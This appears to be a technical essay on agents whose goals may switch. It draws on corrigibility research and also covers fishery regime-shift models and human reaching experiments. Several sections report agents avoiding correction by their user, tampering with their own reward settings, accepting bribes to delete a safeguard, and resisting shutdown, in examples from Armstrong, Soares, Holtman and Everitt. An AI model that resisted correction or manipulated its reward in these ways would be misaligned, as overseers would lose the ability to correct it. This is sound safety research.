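When a client voids a contract, the firm loses the payment but keeps the code it wrote, which it may be able to reuse in the next contract. The $W$ term in the value equation includes this benefit because the finished work is part of the agent's state. An agent under the forfeited rule can therefore have a reason to work early, even though it has no reason to collect its rewards early.

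The same applies to the analyst's report. Suppose it takes nine days to write and is due in nine days, with four equally likely briefs and a hazard of 0.1 per day. If every day of work is specific to one brief, the analyst has to commit on the first day, and the report will fit the final brief with probability 0.54. If seven days go into research that would serve any brief, she can do that work first, and the probability rises to 0.86. In the formula for the gain from waiting, $d$ should therefore count only the steps that tie the agent to one goal. Preparation useful for every goal can begin immediately.

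Earlier instructions can also make later work worse. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned automatically graded tasks into conversations in which the user changes a request before a language-model agent carries it out, and scored the result against the final request. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as outdated and withdrawn information in the conversations increased. Giving the models a correct statement of the final requirements helped, but they still did worse than when they received only the final task. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy on mathematics problems fell steadily as the number of changes grew.

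In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), the goal changed after agents had already altered things on websites. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions or gave answers that didn't fit the new goal. At the hub, a robot that waits until the last step does as well as one that never had an earlier goal. The language models in the conversation tests scored lower after only reading the outdated requests, before carrying any of them out.

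## When ignoring possible switches costs little or nothing

To follow the switch-blind policy, the robot only has to replan when its goal changes. It doesn't need to estimate the hazard or list likely goals. Replanning is much less work than solving the value equation for every pair of state and goal, so it helps to know when the simpler policy loses nothing. The kept rule applies except where noted.

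### When the hazard only changes the discount

If $W$ is the same everywhere, as in a world that resets at every redraw, the hazard only lowers the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-h)$. The switch-blind policy is optimal at $\gamma$, so ignoring switches loses nothing if that policy is also optimal at $\gamma(1-h)$. If the ranking of actions is the same at every discount in between, the policy is also optimal for every smaller hazard, which matters when the agent is unsure of $h$. Checking only the two end discounts can miss a change between them. In the earlier choice between walking and running to a cup, the robot should walk at a hazard of 0 or 0.6 but run at 0.3.

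One kind of plan passes this check automatically. Suppose two plans take equally long, and one of them has earned at least as much as the other by the end of every step. Let $R_t$ be a plan's running total after the reward $r_t$. At a discount factor $x$, a plan that ends at time $T$ is worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} x^t r_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(x^t-x^{t+1}\big)R_t + x^T R_T.$$

For $x$ between 0 and 1, none of the weights on the right is negative, so the plan that is never behind is at least as good at every discount. The argument also covers hazards that vary or that the agent doesn't know, because the probability that a goal has survived can't rise over time.

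For example, a robot collecting parcels might choose between a round that earns 2, 1 and 3 in successive steps and a round that earns 1, 2 and 2. The first round's running total is never lower (2, 3 and 6, against 1, 3 and 5), so the robot should take it however likely a switch is at each step.

If the last reward of the second round is 4 instead, that round's total is 7, and the switch-blind robot chooses it at $\gamma = 0.95$. The first round is better only when $1-x-x^2$ is positive, which requires an effective discount below 0.618, or a hazard above about 0.35. So a plan can fail the running-total test and still be the right choice for most of the hazards the robot is likely to face.

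### When the best move also improves the robot's position

If the robot keeps its position after a switch, it can safely ignore the hazard when the switch-blind action maximizes both $r_g(s,a)+\gamma(1-h)V_g(s')$ and $W(s')$. The first condition means the action is best for the current goal at the effective discount.

This happens on the middle tile of the five-tile hallway, where a step towards the kitchen brings the current goal closer and also raises $W$.

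If the robot starts next to the bedroom, the same condition narrowly fails. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $h = 0.1$, a step towards the kitchen lowers $W$ by 0.010 but raises the current-goal value by 0.089. Walking remains the best move until the hazard reaches about 0.64. Above that, the robot should stand still and wait for a redraw to make the bedroom its goal.

If two routes are equally good for the current goal, the switch-blind policy may pick either, but even a tiny hazard makes the one with the higher $W$ better.

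### How much a short task can lose

When neither condition holds, we can still bound the loss. Suppose a task takes at most $L$ steps, and what happens after a task doesn't depend on how the robot completed it, perhaps because someone always carries the robot back to its dock. Let $B$ be the largest possible difference in value between two policies.

With probability $(1-h)^L$, no redraw comes during those steps. The switch-blind policy is then at least as good as any other, since it is by definition the best policy for a goal that stays the same. If a redraw does come, the policy loses at most $B$. Its expected loss is therefore at most

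$$\big(1-(1-h)^L\big)B.$$

For $h = 0.01$ and $L = 5$, this is about $0.049B$. If the robot keeps its position, a redraw that returns the old goal changes nothing, so we can replace $h$ with $h(1-D(g))$. With two equally likely goals, the bound falls to about $0.025B$. (The derivation assumes that the robot can't affect the hazard, so that a redraw is equally likely under every policy.)

The bound is only useful if $B$ is small too. Suppose each completed task earns a reward of 1. If the worst result of ignoring a switch is a three-step walk back at $\gamma = 0.95$, then $B$ is 0.14 and the expected loss is at most 0.007. But if the robot could get stuck behind a locked door and miss twenty later tasks, $B$ could be as high as 20. The bound is then 0.98, almost the reward for a whole task. The bound is also weaker for long tasks. At a hazard of 0.01, the factor in front of $B$ is 0.39 for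 50 steps and 0.87 for 200, and $B$ itself is usually larger for a longer task.

The actual loss can be far below the bound. In the earlier choice between a short one-way route and a long reversible one, the robot that ignores possible switches takes the short route. At $h = 0.1$ this loses 0.012, whereas the bound is 0.21, since four redraws could matter and $B$ is about 0.6.

Much of the gap comes from leaving out what the switch-blind policy gains when no switch comes. If it is then ahead of every alternative by at least $A$, and $p$ is the probability of a redraw during the task, it remains optimal whenever

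$$(1-p)A \ge pB.$$

The short route is ahead by 0.088 if no redraw comes, which guarantees that it is the right choice up to a hazard of about 0.03. It actually stays better until the hazard reaches 0.09, so even this version of the guarantee is cautious.

### A payment that cancels the hazard

A designer can also make ignoring switches optimal by paying the agent whenever its goal changes. Let $V^0_g(s)$ be the value of state $s$ under goal $g$ if no switch could ever happen. When a redraw in state $s'$ replaces $g$ with $g'$, the agent receives

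$$V^0_g(s') - V_{g'}(s'),$$

where $V_{g'}$ includes any later payments. The new goal is worth $V_{g'}(s')$ to the agent, so goal and payment together are worth $V^0_g(s')$, whichever goal the environment has drawn. The value equation becomes

$$V_g(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_g(s,a)+\gamma\big((1-h)V_g(s')+hV^0_g(s')\big)\big].$$

If we set $V_g = V^0_g$, the two terms in the inner brackets add up to $V^0_g(s')$ and the hazard disappears. This leaves the ordinary equation for a permanent goal, which $V^0_g$ satisfies by definition. For $\gamma$ below 1 there is no other solution, so the agent acts as it would at $h = 0$.

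Suppose the robot in the hallway has just arrived next to the kitchen when its goal changes to the bedroom. It receives $1-0.81 = 0.19$. If it is next to the bedroom when the same change happens, it receives $-0.19$, which cancels its gain from the change.

The payment changes which route is best for the agent, but not for its user. At a hazard of 0.2, a fully compensated robot still takes the short one-way route, as it would with no hazard. But the long reversible route is better for a user who wants a cup, because the payments are no use to that user.

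### Utility indifference

This kind of payment comes from work on controlling AI systems that might resist a change of goal. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI with explosives attached and a person ready to detonate them if it misbehaves. An AI that values its survival has a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong's remedy leaves its utility function $u$ alone except in worlds where a chosen random event, such as a quantum measurement, sets off the explosives. In those worlds he replaces $u$ with

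$$u - U(E_1) + U(E_0),$$

where $U(E_1)$ is the expected utility if the event happens and $U(E_0)$ the expected utility if it doesn't, given the same history up to that point. Both outcomes then have the same expected utility, so the AI makes the same decisions beforehand however likely the event is.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied the idea to a shutdown button. In their model the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It should follow a normal utility function $U_N$ unless they press the button, and a shutdown function $U_S$ if they do. A fixed reward for shutting down works only if it is close to what the agent expects otherwise. If the reward is too low, the agent will sacrifice something to prevent a press, and if it is too high, the agent will sacrifice something to cause one. They therefore add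 a correction that depends on the first action $a_1$:

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

This is again the old goal's value minus the new one's. The agent provably chooses its first action exactly as a $U_N$-maximizer would if it believed nobody would press the button.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the method closest to the payment at a switch, a one-time corrective reward given when an agent's reward function changes at a known time. The paper proves that the agent acts optimally for the old rewards before the change and for the new ones after it. Its example shows why a designer might want an agent not to prepare for its next goal. A robot's first job at a concert is to give wristbands to people old enough to drink. It later works at the bar, where it earns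 rewards for serving anyone with a wristband. With the correction, the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, instead of giving them to everyone so that it can sell more drinks.

Whether an agent gains by causing a switch can depend on how its compensation for the switch is calculated. Suppose its normal goal gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. In the version of Soares and colleagues, the compensation is the normal goal's expected value given that nobody presses the shutdown button. The agent therefore gains by building an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the compensation is 10 and the agent's expected utility rises from 5 to 10, although the coin is still fair. Basing the compensation on the state in which the switch happens avoids this, because the normal goal is worth 0 after tails.

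### An agent with no reason to prepare

More seriously, compensation also covers damage the agent could have prevented. If an action leaves the robot 5 worse off under its next goal, the compensation at the switch rises by 5, so the robot won't give up even a little under its current goal to avoid that damage. Arbital's *Utility indifference* traces the fault to the minus sign in front of the new goal's value, which makes the agent behave as if only the old goal existed.

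Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button would take a little extra work. The agent won't do that work, even if $U_S$ heavily penalizes machines that keep running, because the correction makes up for the penalty. For the same reason, it won't use any resources to keep its own shutdown mechanism working.

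*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates a compensated agent that runs a car factory. Electric cars always earn 1 each. Petrol cars earn 2 each until people press a button after the sixth step, and $-2$ each from then on. In one run, the agent stopped production in the sixth step to improve the petrol line, then never used that line again. In another run, a process was going to disable electric production at step 10. The agent could have stopped it in the third step by giving up one petrol car, but it didn't, so it built nothing from step 10 on.

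### Can the agent be indifferent and still prepare?

Holtman's main remedy is a large penalty in any state from which an agent with the new goal could not earn at least some minimum. The compensation calculation also includes this penalty, so it gives the agent no reason to influence when the button is pressed. With this addition, the factory agent gave up the petrol car and kept electric production running. However, the agent still has no reason to prepare for the new goal beyond securing that minimum.

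Another option is to pay only part of the compensation. If the agent receives a fraction $\kappa$ of it, its position after a switch is worth

$$(1-\kappa)V_{g'}(s') + \kappa V^0_g(s'),$$

so it gives some weight to the next goal. In the two-route example at $h = 0.2$, with $W$ as before, the robot takes the reversible route only if $\kappa$ is below about 0.56. Holtman tried 0.9. The agent then avoided building a second petrol line that it couldn't stop, but it also began to lobby a little over when people would press the button. Any fraction that makes the agent care about its next goal also makes it care whether the switch happens.

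Holtman argues that Soares and colleagues reached part of their conclusion about keeping the switch working because they assumed that nothing in the world could alter the agent's utility function. If a compensated agent can rewrite its own reward function, it has some reason to leave that function intact. The compensation subtracts the reward that a competent pursuer of the new goal could earn, so an agent that rewrote itself to pursue the new goal badly would earn less and not be compensated for the difference. The compensation does cover losses from broken tools, because they reduce what even a competent pursuer could earn.

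An agent can be bribed to remove this protection. In Holtman's simulation, a visitor offered extra petrol cars in return for deleting the compensation, and the agent accepted six. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the agent required 5,006. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that their agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the compensation. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal, so that the agent benefits slightly from keeping the compensation.

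*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) replaces the compensation with a different reward. At each step, the agent's reward is the value its action would have under the original goal if it refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. An extension gives the same property to any new agents the agent builds, which addresses the problem of the heavy machinery. But apart from accepting updates, the agent still chooses the best actions for a goal that never changes, so it has no more reason than a compensated agent to prepare for its next goal.

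There may be no complete solution of this kind. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a shutdown button across a certain class of problems. This class is demanding because the agent can always replace its rewards with a higher constant.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) discusses agents that treat instructions as evidence about what the user wanted all along. Such an agent can plan for several possible instructions, which Everitt and colleagues consider an advantage over agents that ignore future changes. It may also disregard a new instruction that it judges, perhaps wrongly, to be uninformative.

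## When the agent can affect whether its goal switches

A robot that has walked out of earshot is less likely to get a new request, and one that asks its user whether there is anything else is more likely to get one. The hazard then depends on what the agent does, so we write it as $h(s,a)$. If we also collect the terms that contain the hazard, the value equation becomes

$$V_g(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r_g(s,a) + \gamma\Big(V_g(s') + h(s,a)\big(W(s')-V_g(s')\big)\Big)\Big].$$

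The difference $W(s')-V_g(s')$ is the average gain from a redraw in state $s'$. If the current goal is worth more than the average next one, the difference is negative and the agent should try to avoid a redraw. If the current goal is worth less, the agent should try to bring one about. When two actions lead to the same state with hazards $h_1$ and $h_2$, the agent should be willing to give up as much as

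$$\gamma(h_1-h_2)\big(V_g(s')-W(s')\big)$$

to have $h_2$ instead of $h_1$.

### Avoiding a switch, and asking for one

Suppose the robot is one step from a tray holding a coffee and a newspaper. When it gets there, it picks up whichever item its user has asked for, and the episode ends. The coffee earns 1 and the newspaper 0.2, each redraw is equally likely to pick either, and $\gamma = 0.95$. The robot can go through a back corridor, where nobody can call it, or past the user's open door, where the hazard is 0.3. It can also knock on the door and ask the user to make a new request, which makes a redraw certain.

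At the tray, $W$ is 0.6, the average of 1 and 0.2. The table gives the value of each way of getting there.

| What the robot does | Hazard | Value with the coffee request | Value with the newspaper request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the back corridor | 0 | 0.950 | 0.190 |
| Passes the open door | 0.3 | 0.836 | 0.304 |
| Knocks | 1 | 0.570 | 0.570 |

With the coffee request, the robot should take the back corridor, even if this uses up to 0.114 more energy than passing the door. With the newspaper request, it should knock, even if this uses up to 0.38 more energy than taking the corridor.

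These incentives depend on the relative size of each goal's rewards. If a goal is permanent, doubling all its rewards and penalties doesn't change the best policy. But if the newspaper earned 2 instead of 0.2, the robot should knock when it has the coffee request and hide in the corridor when it has the newspaper request. A designer who chooses these rewards is therefore also setting the relative value of the two requests, even without meaning to.

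If the robot can ask more than once, it may reject one request after another. Suppose there is a bell next to the tray, and each ring takes one step, carries a penalty of 0.1 and guarantees a redraw. A robot with the newspaper request can pick up the newspaper and earn 0.2, but if it rings until the user wants coffee, it can expect 0.71. It should keep ringing as long as the penalty per ring is less than 0.37. The bell also makes the open door less harmful to a robot with the coffee request, because the robot can undo an unwelcome switch, so the back corridor's advantage falls from 0.114 to 0.041.

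An agent also has less reason to prevent a switch when it is in a position where a switch would do little harm. In the earlier choice between a short one-way route and a long reversible one, the hazard was 0.1 per step. Turning off the robot's receiver before it leaves, so that no new request arrives on the way, would be worth 0.137 on the short route but only 0.037 on the long one. A robot with its receiver off has no reason to keep its route reversible, so it should take the short one.

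### An agent that judges the future by its present goal

In these examples, the agent's reward comes from whichever goal is active, so rewards under a later goal count as much as rewards under the current one. An agent could instead evaluate the whole future by its current goal. A robot whose current goal is the coffee would then place no value on delivering a newspaper after a switch.

Let $X_g(s)$ be the total reward under $g$ that this agent can expect from state $s$ while $g$ is active. Let $\bar X_g(s)$ be what it can expect just after a redraw, when the new goal decides its actions but $g$ still does the scoring. Then

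$$X_g(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r_g(s,a) + \gamma\Big(X_g(s') + h(s,a)\big(\bar X_g(s')-X_g(s')\big)\Big)\Big].$$

This is the same equation with $\bar X_g$ in place of $W$, but the difference in the inner brackets is never positive. If a redraw produces the goal $g'$, the agent acts for $g'$ until the next redraw. If it had kept $g$, it could have taken the same actions, with the same results and the same chance of another redraw after each one. Since it would choose the best actions for $g$, it would do at least as well by $g$'s standard. The agent therefore never gains from the switch itself, and it loses nothing only if the actions it takes for $g'$ are just as good for $g$.

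When its current goal is the coffee, such a robot values the corridor at 0.95, the open door at 0.81 and knocking at 0.48. When its goal is the newspaper, the values are 0.19, 0.16 and 0.10. It should take the corridor in both cases, even though the newspaper is worth much less. Doubling the rewards and penalties of either goal would not change that choice.

The agent also has no reason to position itself for its next goal. If pursuing the other goals earns nothing under $g$, and $g$ rarely comes back, $\bar X_g$ is close to zero. That leaves only the reward under $g$ at the effective discount, so the agent should hurry much as it would in a world that resets. It may even gain by making its other goals harder to pursue. If the robot hid the newspaper, it could only wait at the tray after a switch to the newspaper goal, and the coffee request might return while it waited.

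### Three agents among rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare agents of both kinds in a small grid world. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and in every step it receives

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The two settings $\theta$ are the agent's current reward function, and each is either $+1$ or $-1$. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the settings start out rewarding rocks. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects the settings. Each setting also has its own tile, which flips the setting whenever the agent stands on it. The user is counting on the agent not to avoid the user's tile or touch the setting tiles.

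A standard reward maximizer adds up $R(S_t;\theta_t)$, scoring each state by the settings in force at that time. Its best policy is to set both settings to $+1$ and then collect both rocks and diamonds. It is like the robot at the bell, except that it can choose its new goal instead of drawing one at random.

The alternative is for the agent to add up $R(S_t;\theta_k)$, where $\theta_k$ are the settings when it plans. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. This approach removes the agent's reason to make the settings more generous, because it judges every plan by the present settings. How the agent deals with the user still depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour.

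| Design | Scores later states by | Expects its later actions to serve | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The settings at that time | The settings at that time | Sets both to $+1$, collects everything |
| Plans for its own change | The present settings | The settings at that time | Avoids the user and the tiles, gathers rocks |
| Plans as if no change will come | The present settings | The present settings | Passes the user, leaves the tiles alone, gathers diamonds |

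An agent that plans for a change in its goal can foresee that if it meets the user, it will later remove the rocks it has gathered. That would be a loss under its current goal, so it avoids the user. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that agents would protect their reward functions for this reason.

An agent following the switch-blind policy plans as if its goal will not change. It sets out to collect rocks, passes the user because it has no reason to avoid them, and then gathers diamonds under the corrected settings. Its behaviour can be inconsistent over time, since it may push rocks into the goal area and later remove them to make room for diamonds. It also has no reason to look for the user, so it would have kept collecting rocks if the user had been standing out of its way. In the tray example, a switch-blind robot is indifferent between the corridor and the route past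 the open door, so it goes past the door if the corridor takes even slightly more effort. Going past the door loses 0.14 when judged by the robot's present goal of coffee.

Everitt and colleagues derive their claims from diagrams of cause and effect. An agent can have a reason to influence its reward function only if some chain of causes leads from its action, through the reward function, to the rewards it is maximizing. Such a chain exists for the agent that plans for its own change. Its action now changes the later settings of its reward function, those settings change its later action, and that action changes a state that will be scored with the present settings. There is no such chain for the agent that expects no change. The diagrams can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, so Everitt and colleagues claim only that the standard agent *may* have a reason to tamper.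 It would have none, for example, if its reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state.

The claims about the other two agents need assumptions:

- The reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. An agent might otherwise change it to convince others that it will cooperate.
- Rewards are *state-based*, so the present settings score what happens in the world and not what the later settings are.
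- The reward function is *uninformative* about how the world will change. If it weren't, the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

Given all three, the agent that plans for its own change can have no aim regarding its reward function except to preserve it. The agent that expects no change needs only privacy and state-based rewards to have no reason to influence its reward function at all, since it plans as if it will never see the later settings. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many real situations will not fully satisfy these assumptions. They also don't name a winner. An agent that protects its reward function is preferable if accidents are the main danger, and one that ignores changes is preferable if the user needs to make corrections. (Which of them a learning algorithm produces may depend on whether it learns from the actions the agent actually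 takes, as the algorithm SARSA does, or from the best available ones, as Q-learning does.)

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that seek correction. One treats instructions as evidence about what the user wanted all along, and goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user is trustworthy. Another optimizes the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there, so it gains nothing by manipulating the real reward function. Both can welcome correction because it changes only their beliefs about the goal. But they can still have a reason to obtain more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user.

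### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

Omohundro's argument is part of the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the claim that a superintelligent AI would probably pursue certain subgoals whatever its ultimate goals were, because those subgoals are useful for almost any goal. Preserving its own goals is supposed to be one of these subgoals, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that it is not.

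Southan and colleagues distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing those ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis is about means, since it is supposed to hold whatever the ends are. Suppose a painter wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and spends the first day painting, as she should. On the second day she leaves the wall half finished, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't neglecting the means to any goal of hers. In their view, an agent that gives up a goal in this way never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

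The *wide-scope* view of rationality suggests a similar conclusion. On this view, an agent is incoherent if it intends an end and believes that some means is necessary for it, but doesn't intend the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to restore coherence: the agent can intend the means, drop the end, or stop believing that the means is necessary. A common objection is that these don't seem equally rational. Someone who wants to pass an exam but dislikes studying shouldn't resolve this by deciding that studying is unnecessary, and giving up on the exam can also seem worse than studying.

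The most natural reply to the timing argument is that the painter makes her mistake on the first day. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't finish it without the button. Keeping the goal is a necessary means to achieving it, and she declines to take that means, so her decision is irrational whatever she wants the next day. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and accept that it would normally be irrational for an agent to make sure she will later lack the means to her goal, as it would be if the painter threw away her brushes. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because by the time the failure comes, it is no longer a failure by the agent's own standard.

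Another reply is that the argument describes a short-sighted agent. A machine that wants only to maximize the paperclips it makes in the next step may not care if that step also changes its goal to baking cakes. A machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible over its lifetime does care, because after the change it would stop making them. But the two sides disagree even about agents with foresight. The painter can foresee the half-finished wall, and they disagree about whether it counts against her decision.

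That depends on which goal we use to evaluate the future. If we evaluate both days by the painter's present goal, leaving the button alone is a mistake, for the same reason that the robot with the coffee request should avoid the open door. If we evaluate each day by the goal she has that day, she loses nothing by leaving the wall unfinished. These two evaluations correspond to the grid world's sums of $R(S_t;\theta_k)$ and $R(S_t;\theta_t)$, respectively.

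Southan and colleagues conclude that rationality permits an agent to drop its goal, not that it recommends doing so. Neither sum quite supports this. Under the first, dropping the goal usually lowers the agent's total. Under the second, an agent that maximizes its total should drop its goal whenever an easier one is available, as the robot at the bell does. For rationality to permit both keeping and dropping the goal, the two options would have to be equally good, or the standard of rationality would have to be one that doesn't maximize either sum.

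The timing argument does show that advice about means cannot by itself settle which sum an agent should maximize. Someone who predicts that an AI will protect its goals also assumes that the AI judges later states by its present goal, which is a claim about how the AI works. Southan accepts in discussion that AI systems might plausibly have such self-preserving preferences, and says the paper opposes only the argument from instrumental convergence. Other arguments for expecting goal preservation may still succeed.

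### Four kinds of regime shift in a fishery

Economists have worked out a similar problem for natural resources. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, consider a manager who sells fish at a constant price $p$ and wants the highest discounted revenue. At a random time, the fishery may suffer a *regime shift*, an abrupt change for the worse. Let $s$ be the stock of fish, $q$ the catch, $\delta$ the discount rate and $\lambda(s)$ the hazard rate. The stock grows at the rate $G_1(s)$ before the shift and $G_2(s)$ after it, and the fishery is worth $V_1(s)$ before and $V_2(s)$ after. Then

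$$\delta V_1(s) = \max_q\big\{\,pq + V_1'(s)\big(G_1(s)-q\big) + \lambda(s)\big(V_2(s)-V_1(s)\big)\big\}.$$

The last term has the same form as $h(s,a)(W-V_g)$ in the value equation. Solving the problem gives the stock that the manager should maintain until the shift comes:

$$G_1'(s) = \delta + \lambda(s)\Big(1-\frac{V_2'(s)}{p}\Big) + \lambda'(s)\,\frac{V_1(s)-V_2(s)}{p}.$$

With no hazard, this equation becomes $G_1'(s)=\delta$. The manager leaves fish in the water until the extra growth from one more fish falls to the discount rate. A larger right-hand side means a smaller stock, because each extra fish adds less growth as the stock rises. The middle term is the risk that a fish left in the water loses its value. The final term is negative if a larger stock makes the shift less likely, so it favours leaving more fish.

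Polasky and colleagues distinguish four cases:

- If the stock collapses at a constant hazard, both $V_2$ and $V_2'$ are zero, and the condition becomes $G_1'(s)=\delta+\lambda$. The hazard only adds to the discount rate, so the manager should fish harder.
- If the stock collapses but a larger stock lowers the hazard, the manager has a reason to fish harder and a reason to hold back. Either can win.
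- If the shift only slows the stock's growth, at a constant hazard, the manager should ignore the threat. After the shift there will be more fish than the new conditions justify, and the manager can catch the surplus at once and sell it for $p$. One more fish is therefore worth $p$ with or without the shift, so $V_2'(s)=p$ and the hazard drops out.
- If the shift slows growth and a larger stock lowers the hazard, only the final term remains, and the manager should keep more fish. $V_1$ must be larger than $V_2$, because a manager with the faster growth could copy the best plan for the slower one and still come out ahead.

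Polasky and colleagues use the example growth curves $G_1(s)=s(1-s)$ and $G_2(s)=s(1-s/0.75)$, so the original waters can hold a stock of 1. With a discount rate of 5% and no threat, the best stock is 0.475. The table gives the best stock under a threat, where both hazards are 0.1 when the waters are half full.

| Effect of the shift | Constant hazard, 0.1 | Hazard that falls with the stock, $0.2(1-s)$ |
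|---|---|---|
| Stock collapses | 0.425 | 0.625 |
| Growth slows | 0.475 | 0.512 |

In the top right cell, the reason to hold back is much stronger than the reason to fish harder. If the stock had less influence on the hazard, with a hazard of $0.11-0.02s$, the best stock under a threat of collapse would be 0.441, and the manager should fish harder than with no threat.

In the terms used for goals, a collapse at a constant hazard makes the manager hurry, because what follows is the same whatever state the fishery was in. A shift to slower growth at a constant hazard makes the switch-blind policy optimal, because no choice of stock would reduce the loss, even though the shift may destroy a quarter of the fishery's value.

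That result is also fragile, because it requires a constant price and a manager who can catch any number of fish at once. Nkuiya and Diekert note in *Stochastic growth and regime shift risk in renewable resource management* (2023) that in later models where income does not rise in proportion to the catch, the threat of slower growth can make it best to fish harder.

### A fishery that may close

Nkuiya and Diekert's own model is about a fishery that may close for good. After the closure the manager earns nothing, though the fish may be perfectly healthy, as when an oil spill scares off customers or political pressure leads to a ban. In each period the manager decides how many fish $y$ to leave in the water. The weather multiplies their growth $G(y)$ by a random factor $Z$ with an average of 1, and the fishery closes with probability $h(y)$, which may fall as $y$ rises. If catching a fish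 costs $c(y)$, the best choice satisfies

$$p-c(y) = \gamma\big(1-h(y)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,G'(y)\,V'\big] - \gamma h'(y)\,\mathbb{E}[V],$$

where $V$ is the fishery's value in the next period. The left side is the profit from catching one more fish now. On the right are that fish's contribution to later catches, if the fishery stays open, and its contribution to keeping the fishery open.

When the closure risk is constant and fishing costs nothing, the condition reduces to $\gamma(1-h)G'(y)=1$. The effective discount factor is $\gamma(1-h)$, so the manager should hurry exactly as an agent does in a world that resets. If the risk rises steeply enough with the catch, the manager should be more cautious.

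They also find that a known end date matters only when the manager can influence the risk. If the risk is constant, the manager should leave the same number of fish in every period except the last. If leaving more fish lowers the risk, the best number to leave changes over time, because keeping the fishery open is worth less when fewer seasons remain. Similarly, the robot should spend less effort avoiding a switch when the episode is nearly over.

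### How fisheries differ from goals

The fishery manager wants money both before and after the shift, so $V_1$ and $V_2$ are in the same units. The shift slows growth or ends the income, so a manager never gains from causing one. The fishery results include cases of hurrying, ignoring the threat and avoiding it, but none like the robot that knocks on the door. With two different goals, there is no common unit until a designer decides how many newspapers a coffee is worth, and $W$ can easily be higher than $V_g$.

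For an agent that judges everything by its present goal, the models with slower growth understate the harm of a goal switch. Their manager still tries to earn as much as possible after the shift, whereas a robot whose goal has changed no longer tries to serve the old one. The closure model fits better, because after a ban the fish are still there but someone else decides what happens to them. However, the ban is permanent, while a goal may return at the next redraw. Polasky and colleagues also assume a single, irreversible shift, and say that allowing shifts in both directions would change their results.

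Nobody in these models wants the regime shift, so an action that makes it less likely counts as precaution. But a user who gives a robot a new request wants the goal to change. In the grid world, the agent that walks around the user is also being cautious according to its current reward function, so it never learns that it should be gathering diamonds.

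## How people move when a target may change

People also hover between possible targets. Someone who has to start reaching before knowing which of two objects to touch can aim between them and turn towards the right one on the way. Experimenters can measure hovering by the hand's initial direction and check whether people hover when it helps and not otherwise.

Most of these experiments use a "go-before-you-know" task. A person sees two possible targets, starts moving at a signal, and learns which one is real only after the hand has travelled a few centimetres. The person has no current goal at the start, but only the final target counts, as under the judged-at-end rule. Someone with one target and a 20% chance of a switch to another therefore faces the same decision as someone with two possible targets at odds of 80 to 20.

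The task covers only a small part of the goal-switching problem. Reaching the old target early earns nothing, so people have no reason to rush for a reward. The target changes at most once and the reach takes less than a second, so people don't have to prepare for a series of goals. The experiments can test where people "wait" when the target may change once and they know the deadline.

### Two explanations for aiming in between

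Many researchers explain movements aimed between two possible targets as *motor averaging*: the brain prepares a separate movement to each target and the two plans blend, whether or not the result is useful. The alternative is *performance optimization*, in which the brain prepares a single movement that suits an uncertain target. Only the second account treats aiming between the targets as a policy people choose for its benefits.

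The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they usually predict the same movement. The average of a reach to the left and a reach to the right goes straight ahead, which is also a good direction if either target may turn out to be the true one. An experimenter can separate the accounts by making the middle a bad place to aim. Optimization predicts that people will then stop aiming there, whereas averaging can explain that change only with an extra mechanism. The experimenter can also look for cases where the best movement through the middle differs from the average of the two direct ones.

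### Targets that jump

In *Hedging Your Bets*, Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015) trained ten people to move a cursor from the centre of a circle through one of eight targets, starting the movement on the last of four tones. On 30% of trials, the target jumped around the circle by 45°, 90° or 135° at a random moment between 150 and 550 milliseconds before the last tone.

The direction people moved depended on how long after the target's jump they started moving. After a 45° jump, one typical participant aimed at the old target if the hand left within 200 milliseconds and at the new one if it left after more than 350. Between those times, the aim shifted gradually from one to the other. After a 135° jump, the same person switched abruptly at about 350 milliseconds, with only a few movements in between. All ten people changed direction more abruptly after larger jumps. So did six others in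 a version with only two possible targets, where the target could jump to only one place.

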